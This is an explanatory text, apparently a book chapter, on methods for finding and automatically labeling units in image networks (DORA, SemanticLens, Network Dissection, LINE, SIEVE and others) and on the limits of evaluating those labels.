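Averaging also lowers the rank of units that have a large effect on only a few images. Suppose one unit adds 10 points to a category's score on 1% of its images and nothing on the others, while a second unit adds 0.5 points on every image. Their importances are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second ranks higher, even though it may never change the network's answer and the first may change it on every image where it adds points. Units that lower a category's score have negative importance and never reach the top five.

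### Units unlike the others in their layer

A network can have a fault that nobody has thought to test for. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, therefore looked for units that differ from the rest of their layer, without asking what the units contribute to. For each unit, they synthesized a few images that activate it strongly, showed these to the network, and recorded the average activation of every unit in the layer. This gives a list of numbers $r_i$ for each unit *i*. The distance between two units depends on the angle between their lists:

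$$d(i, j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{1 - \cos(r_i, r_j)}$$

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. An advantage of synthesized images is that they don't require the training photographs. For example, one unit in a CLIP network responds to *Star Wars*. The synthesized image shows this, but the top photographs from ImageNet don't, because ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures.

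The outlier detector Local Outlier Factor then compares the density of units around each unit with the density around its nearest neighbors. Bykov and colleagues usually flagged and inspected the most isolated 1% of units.

| Network | Units in the layer | Units flagged | Reported text or watermark detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 4 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
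| DenseNet121, looser cutoff | 1,024 | 35 | 2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 6 | 0 |

ImageNet has no category for watermarks, so a unit that detects them has learned a shortcut. In ResNet18, the detector flagged one such unit, unit 154, whose synthesized images contain shapes like Chinese characters. (Bykov and colleagues write that the detector flagged five units in ResNet18, but they list six.) They put random characters on photographs and found that the unit responded more strongly to a marked photograph than to an unmarked one 94% of the time. Its nearest neighbors behaved similarly, although the detector hadn't flagged them. When they fed the synthesized images for unit 154 and these neighbors back into the network, it often classified them as cartons. Other researchers had already found that ImageNet's photographs of cartons tend to have Chinese watermarks.

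Such units can survive further training. Bykov and colleagues retrained all of DenseNet121's weights on chest X-rays, and its detector of Latin text still worked almost as well as before.

Going by the table, a person has to look at only about one unit in a hundred. The same cutoff would leave about 55 channels in the module outputs of Inception V1. But the Latin text detector in DenseNet121 appeared only when the researchers flagged 3.5% of the units, and nobody knows in advance where to stop. Many flagged units are also harmless. In the CLIP network, the most isolated unit responds to white backgrounds, and the other five seem to detect things that are rare but natural.

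In a controlled test, the choice of outlier detector determined which of two measures worked better. Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 categories of photographs and ten of handwritten digits, then checked whether the ten digit outputs stood out. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their distance scored 0.87 with Local Outlier Factor, while an ordinary correlation between activations scored 0.53. With another detector, their distance scored 0.72 and the correlation scored 1.00.

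The method would miss a fault shared by many units. If a quarter of a layer's units responded to watermarks, they would be close neighbors and none would look unusual. The method may also miss a unit with two meanings, because its list is an average over images of both and may look ordinary. A flagged unit may be unusual without affecting the network's answers, so a person still has to check whether it does.

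### Searching for units by meaning

A person who already knows what to worry about can search for units that respond to it. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced a tool for this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. SemanticLens uses an image-text model such as CLIP. For each unit, it takes the 30 or so images that activate the unit most, crops each to the part that caused the response, converts the crops into lists of numbers with CLIP, and averages the lists. CLIP can convert text into the same kind of list, so someone can type "watermark" and get the units whose averages are most similar to the list for that word.

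In a ResNet-50, a search for "person" found one unit that responds to hijabs and another that responds to dark skin. The network uses the second unit to recognize steel drums. Someone auditing the network for bias would want to see both units, but a ranking by accuracy might not put either near the top.

A search finds only what someone thinks to look for, so Dreyer and colleagues also use the space to sort units into groups. For the category "ox", they listed valid features, such as curved horns, and spurious ones, such as palm trees. The program compares each unit with both lists and separately estimates how much the unit contributes to the network's answer. A person can then focus on the units that contribute a lot but match neither list. With an initial, shorter list of features, these included units for an Indian person, a palm tree and a watermark, all of which often appear in the photographs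 of oxen. In all 26 other categories they tested, the network relied partly on spurious or background features, such as snow for shovels.

The sorting depends on what CLIP can recognize in a unit's top images. A unit with two meanings is placed between them and may match neither description well, which at least sends it to the person for inspection. A unit that responds most strongly to horns and less strongly to palm trees is a worse case, because it matches the valid list and nobody looks at it again. Units that are close together in the space also aren't necessarily interchangeable. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a fish, which have similar meanings but may need to be told apart by the network.

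Finding the suspicious units may not be enough to locate a fault either. In a VGG-16 that detects skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues found units for rulers, band-aids and reddened skin, none of which should influence the diagnosis. They removed 40 of the 512 units in the last layer before the output. Accuracy on melanomas without such distractions rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when they gave images without melanoma a red tint, accuracy on those images still fell by more than 20%. Some of the influence must have come through units the search hadn't picked out, and only retraining the network reduced it substantially.

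Features that are harmless alone can also mislead the network in combination. Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that contained no ox but showed an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart. When only one of these was present, the network's score for "ox" was almost always lower than for real photographs of oxen. When all three were present, "ox" was among the network's top five guesses for more than half of the pictures. A person who tested the corresponding units one at a time would probably have judged them all harmless.

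## Having machines describe the units

A ranking sets the order in which a person inspects units, but the person still has to work out what each one detects. If a program could write the descriptions, Molnar's third premise, that a person must look at every picture, would no longer hold. Researchers have built such programs since 2017, for much the same reason Molnar gives. Zhou and colleagues wrote that human evaluation can't keep up with networks as large as ResNet.

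### Matching channels to labeled pixels

Network Dissection, the method behind the rotation experiment, treats each channel as a program that marks one kind of thing in photographs, and checks its marks against existing labels. Bau and colleagues combined several labeled image collections into one called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, and most labels apply to individual pixels. The method takes five steps for each channel:

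1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labeled image, and mark every pixel where the enlarged value reaches the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels labeled for each concept, using

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels that are both marked and labeled}}{\text{pixels that are marked, labeled or both}}$$

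5. Name the channel after the concept with the highest score if that score is above 0.04. Otherwise, count the channel as unmatched.

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels in total, so the channel marks about 500. If 4,000 pixels are labeled "dog" and the channel marks 300 of them, the union has 500 + 4,000 − 300 = 4,200 pixels. The score is 300 / 4,200 = 0.071, so the channel counts as a dog detector. It would still count with only 174 marked pixels on dogs, even though almost two thirds of its strongest responses would then be to something else.

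Still, 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because a channel marks so few pixels that it often can't score much higher. Even if all 500 marked pixels were on dogs, the score would be only 0.125. Broden assigns one of eleven colors to every pixel, so each color covers about 9% of pixels on average. A channel that marked only pixels of a color that common would score about 0.055.

In Molnar's VGG example, 193 of the 512 channels in one layer, or 38%, matched no concept. Some of these may be impossible to describe, while others may detect something that Broden has no label for. An experiment by Bau and colleagues suggests that missing labels are a large part of the problem. They used an AlexNet trained to recognize places, whose units people had already described. New raters saw 15 image patches per unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them.

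| Layer | Units that people could describe | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Across all five layers, raters accepted about 58% of the automatic labels and 83% of the human ones, counting only units that people could describe. The automatic labels did worst in the first layer, where almost every describable unit detects a color or texture. Broden has only 11 colors and 47 textures, compared with 584 objects.

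The labels for Inception V1 have similar errors. The researchers who cataloged its early channels compared their own descriptions with Network Dissection's labels for mixed3b. Many channels that seemed to them to detect curves, boundaries or eyes weakly matched something else, often an object that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. The best match for channel 372 was "cat", but the channel seems to detect whiskers pointing left. Broden couldn't have supplied that description, because Bau and colleagues merged labels that differ only in words such as "left" and "top".

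*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes two further objections. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, even in the network that scored best, and a match doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognize the concept. Later ablation experiments by Bau and colleagues partly answer the second objection. In their scene network, channels that were among the four most important for many categories tended to match a concept more closely. But this is a tendency across a layer, so any particular label could still be irrelevant to how the network uses that channel.

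### Descriptions without labeled pixels

Later methods no longer need labeled pixels. MILAN, from 2022, uses a captioning program that its developers trained on descriptions of image regions written by people. Given the regions that activate a unit most, it looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid \text{regions}) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term favors descriptions that fit the regions. The second penalizes descriptions that would be common for any image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, "animal" would often score higher than "snout". The penalty may partly explain why MILAN, according to *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), often misses broad concepts and produces descriptions that are too specific.

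CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, doesn't need human descriptions for training either. It uses CLIP to score how well each word in a long list fits each of a set of test images (probe images). It then labels a unit with the word whose scores best match the unit's activations on those images. Someone still has to supply the word list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.

If every top image shows both a dog and a tennis ball, neither method can determine which one the channel detects. MAIA, from 2024, can test this. It is an agent built on a language model that also accepts images, and it has tools for finding a unit's top images, generating new images and editing them. It can generate a dog without a ball, measure the activation, and use the result to choose the next experiment. OpenMAIA, from 2025, replaces the commercial model with open-source ones.

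### LINE: proposing and testing labels in a loop

LINE keeps the experiments but gives the language model much less freedom than MAIA. It needs only the unit's activations, without access to the network's weights. The procedure for one unit is:

1. Measure the unit's average activation on 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Put the five highest-scoring category names and five random ones on a scoreboard.
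2. Have a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, read the scoreboard and propose a new concept of one to three words.
3. Generate five pictures of the concept with Stable Diffusion XL, varying the camera angle and lighting.
4. Run the pictures through the network, and add the concept to the scoreboard with the unit's average activation as its score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then ask the language model for a concept that summarizes the top three and test that too.
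6. Return the concept with the highest score.

For one unit, the scoreboard began with names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop then produced "weightlifting", which scored higher. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower than "weightlifting", so it didn't become the label. Across the networks tested, about a quarter of the final labels came from the language model, and the rest were ImageNet category names from the first step.

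Each unit took an average of 381 to 534 seconds on one data-center graphics processor, depending on the network, and 88% of that time was spent generating pictures. At those rates, the 5,488 module outputs of Inception V1 would take 581 to 814 processor-hours. A person who spent one minute per channel would finish in 91 hours, but processors can run in parallel and without breaks. Zaigrajew and colleagues give no price. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, a label would cost 21 to 30 cents, less than half of MAIA's lowest price of 65 cents.

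#### How good the labels are

The main benchmark, CoSy, generates pictures from a unit's label and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. Its AUC score is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. A second test uses an image-text model to score how well the label fits each photograph in a dataset, then measures the correlation between these scores and the unit's activations.

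| Average over six networks, 100 units each | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

INVERT chooses among ImageNet category names. Describe-and-Dissect captions crops of the top images, then has a language model summarize the captions.

LINE's lead in AUC comes partly from its similarity to the benchmark. LINE searches for words whose Stable Diffusion XL images activate the unit, and the benchmark scores descriptions by the same criterion, using the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to another generator, its AUC fell but stayed above that of the other methods.

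LINE's lead in correlation is less convincing because a software fault affected Describe-and-Dissect on the two vision transformers. On the four ResNets alone, Describe-and-Dissect's correlation averages 0.058, slightly above LINE's 0.056.

All of these correlations are tiny. A correlation of 0.047 means that the label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in the unit's activation across photographs. Low correlations are partly unavoidable with short labels. A concept that appears in one photograph in 1,000 and raises the activation by five standard deviations gives a correlation of only about 0.16. But the figures undermine Zaigrajew and colleagues' claim that their labels fit the full range of activations. Someone who knows the label can predict that pictures of the concept will activate the unit strongly, but very little about its response to an ordinary photograph.

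### Discarding labels that fail a test

A program can also test its labels and keep only those that pass. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, argue that earlier methods produce a description for every unit, even if the unit has no clear function. Their method, SIEVE, takes the network's activations, a set of photographs and a list of possible concepts, and works in three stages:

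1. **Select.** Divide the unit's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation. If the ratio is below 10, the unit has no clear preference, so leave it without a description. Otherwise, take its top 20 photographs.
2. **Hypothesize.** Crop each photograph to the region that activates the unit most, and group similar crops. For each group, use CLIP to choose the two concepts on the list that fit best.
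3. **Verify.** Generate pictures of each concept and measure the activation rate, meaning the share of pictures that activate the unit more than 99% of ordinary photographs do. Discard the concepts with below-average rates.

For one unit in a ResNet-18, the method generated the hypotheses "small round beards" and "curly dense coat." Their activation rates were 26% and 98%, so it kept only the second. The method groups the crops before describing them, so it can also give a polysemantic unit several descriptions.

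On the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86.3%. The best result for CLIP-Dissect was 57.9%, while MILAN reached 46.1% and Network Dissection 45.0%. Ji and colleagues say SIEVE's labels activate their units about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method.

The comparison is unfair because SIEVE's average leaves out the labels it discarded. If four labels had activation rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, their average would be 60%. Discarding the last two would raise it to 85% without improving any label. Ji and colleagues also ran SIEVE without the verification stage and got 72.9%. That is 15 points above CLIP-Dissect instead of 28, and some of that advantage may come from leaving out the hardest units in the first stage.

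The network's class outputs provide a better check because researchers already know what each one should detect. A text model scores each label by its similarity to the correct category name. On ResNet-50, SIEVE scores 0.791, while CLIP-Dissect scores 0.787 or 0.794, depending on the word list. So the verification stage is useful for deciding which labels to trust, but there is little evidence that SIEVE finds better labels. Ji and colleagues report no cost per unit.

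### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Generating pictures from a label can't reveal that the label is too narrow. Suppose a unit responds to every breed of dog and the program labels it "malamute". Every generated malamute is a dog, so the label could get a perfect activation rate without showing that the unit also responds to poodles. People who check only the top images would miss the opposite error, such as the label "dog" for a unit that responds only to malamutes.

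Network Dissection's overlap score falls when a unit marks pixels without the concept's label or misses pixels that have it. It works only for concepts that someone has labeled.

A single label also leaves out what else activates the unit. For one unit in a ViT-B, LINE returned "park bench" with an AUC of 0.95, but "magpie" scored almost as high on the scoreboard. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that reducing a polysemantic unit to one label can give auditors false confidence, and recommend reporting the full scoreboard. With ten starting concepts, ten proposals and a summary, each unit has 21 entries. For the module outputs of Inception V1, a person would have to read about 115,000 entries, twice the number of pictures in the textbook estimate.

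### Whether another set of photographs would give the same label

Most labeling methods depend on a set of probe images, and a different set might produce a different label. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) calculate how large the effect can be. They point out that labeling a unit is like training a network in reverse, because it searches for a concept that fits part of the network instead of a network that fits a human concept. Both searches rely on a limited sample, so the same mathematics applies.

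Suppose a program picks the best-fitting of |*C*| concepts, according to some measure of fit between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true fit of its choice is below that of the best concept on the list by no more than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where *m* is the number of probe images that count for the measure. The table applies this to 1,197 concepts and 50,000 images, with δ = 5%. It assumes that the unit counts as active on 5% of the images and that each concept appears in 50 of them, about as many as an ImageNet category has.

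| Measure of fit | Images that count | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often the unit and the concept agree | 50,000 | 0.02 |
| IoU on whole images | about 2,500 | 0.09 |
| Recall: how often the unit is active when the concept is present | 50 | 0.66 |

Accuracy has the tightest guarantee but is nearly useless for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image per thousand, a unit that never activates agrees with it 99.9% of the time. Recall is more informative, but its guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 0.66, which makes it almost meaningless. Reducing that shortfall to 0.1 would take about 2,150 images of each concept, or 2.2 million probe images if the concepts stayed as rare as they are now. Real errors are usually smaller than these worst cases, but Yan and colleagues' simulations confirm that estimates of recall are much less reliable for a rare concept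 than estimates of IoU.

The length of the concept list matters much less. Expanding it from 1,197 to 20,000 concepts raises the last figure only from 0.66 to 0.74. Adding words to the list is therefore an easy way to reduce the number of units without a suitable label, but finding enough photographs of rare things is still difficult.

Yan and colleagues also propose a way to measure how stable a label is. They draw a new set of probe images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and label the unit again. After 100 rounds, they list the labels from most to least frequent, stopping once the list covers at least 95 rounds. If the list has only one label, the choice of images hardly affects the result. A long list is a reason for a person to look at the unit.

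Yan and colleagues used Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect to label units in ResNet-50. Network Dissection gave more stable and concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and often abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but it sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection had missed, such as "birding" for unit 89. They suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of a unit's response as well as its strength.

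A stable label isn't necessarily correct. The list is guaranteed to include the right concept only if that concept was among the candidates and fits clearly better than the others. Network Dissection might assign "cat" to the whisker detector in all 100 rounds because no candidate is closer. An unstable label can also be harmless, for instance if it alternates between "bird" and "birding".

### High scores without reading the description

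Researchers often have a second program score the descriptions, and that score can be misleading too. The clearest evidence comes from language models, whose units respond to text. In a common test, a language model reads a description and several short passages with some words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tried to pass this test while ignoring the description.

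In the stored test data for 500 units of the language model GPT-2, passages that activated the unit averaged 1.9 marks, while those that didn't averaged 3.6. Chen wrote a rule that only counts marks. When given the number of marks in the non-activating passages, the rule was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models given the descriptions. A rule that wasn't given this number was right 90.2% of the time on another 500 units, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

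The language models may not have used the shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the test so that the number of marks gave no clue to the answer, one of the original scorers did just as well as before. The study also found no evidence that the shortcut changes which units rank as better described. But a score of 84% means little if a rule that ignores the description can do better. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's result next to every score, and checking that the score drops when each unit is given another unit's description.

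The same check would be useful for image networks. If generated pictures activated units more strongly than photographs regardless of content, even a wrong label would have an AUC above 0.5. The control experiment with uninformative reference images similarly showed that people can pass the forced-choice task by elimination.

A high score also doesn't show that a network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found in a 2026 study, cited by Chen, that automatic scores hardly distinguish trained language models from ones with random weights. A second study found much the same for sparse autoencoders with random directions. Both results concern text, but the untrained ResNet-50 is a similar case among image networks, since its units scored above chance for readability. The scores aren't necessarily wrong, since "red" may accurately describe a unit with random weights.

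### What is left for people to do

Many defenders of automatic labels want labels that are good enough to search, so that people can examine the units a search finds. They don't expect the labels to be fully reliable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey mostly about language models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend that programs label every unit and that people study the ones whose labels suggest a safety problem.

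Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of Inception V1's 5,488 module-output channels respond to watermarks. The automatic labels mention watermarks for 16 of them and, wrongly, for 2% of the other channels, or 109. A search for "watermark" then returns 125 channels, so a person could inspect those in about two hours, at one minute each, instead of all 5,488. Most of the 125 labels are wrong, but the person can see this from the pictures and loses little time. SemanticLens, which searches units by meaning without giving them fixed labels, saves work in the same way.

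The four channels that the search missed are a bigger problem. A person would have to inspect about 2,800 of the 5,363 other channels at random for a 95% chance of finding even one of them. Searching labels is therefore a good way to find examples of a problem, but it can't reliably show that no others exist.

Barez and colleagues also recommend that people check a random sample of all labels, for example 5%, without knowing which ones the program has already flagged as doubtful. For Inception V1's module outputs, a 5% sample would be 274 channels, enough to estimate the share of wrong labels to within about 6 percentage points. Checking each description on 90 chosen images costs 72 cents, so the sample would cost about $200. Even for ViT-22B, a few hundred labels would be enough for an estimate this precise.

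A program with a low overall error rate can still mislabel every unit of a particular type. Barez and colleagues warn that a program can repeat the same mistake in everything it labels, whereas people are more likely to make different mistakes. For example, if the image generator can't draw a particular skin condition, LINE will give a low score to the correct label for every unit that detects it. Running the program again wouldn't help, and a random sample of units might contain none of these. Barez and colleagues suggest testing the program on units whose function people already know. For Inception V1, these could include the curve detectors and channel 372, the whisker detector that Network Dissection matched with "cat".
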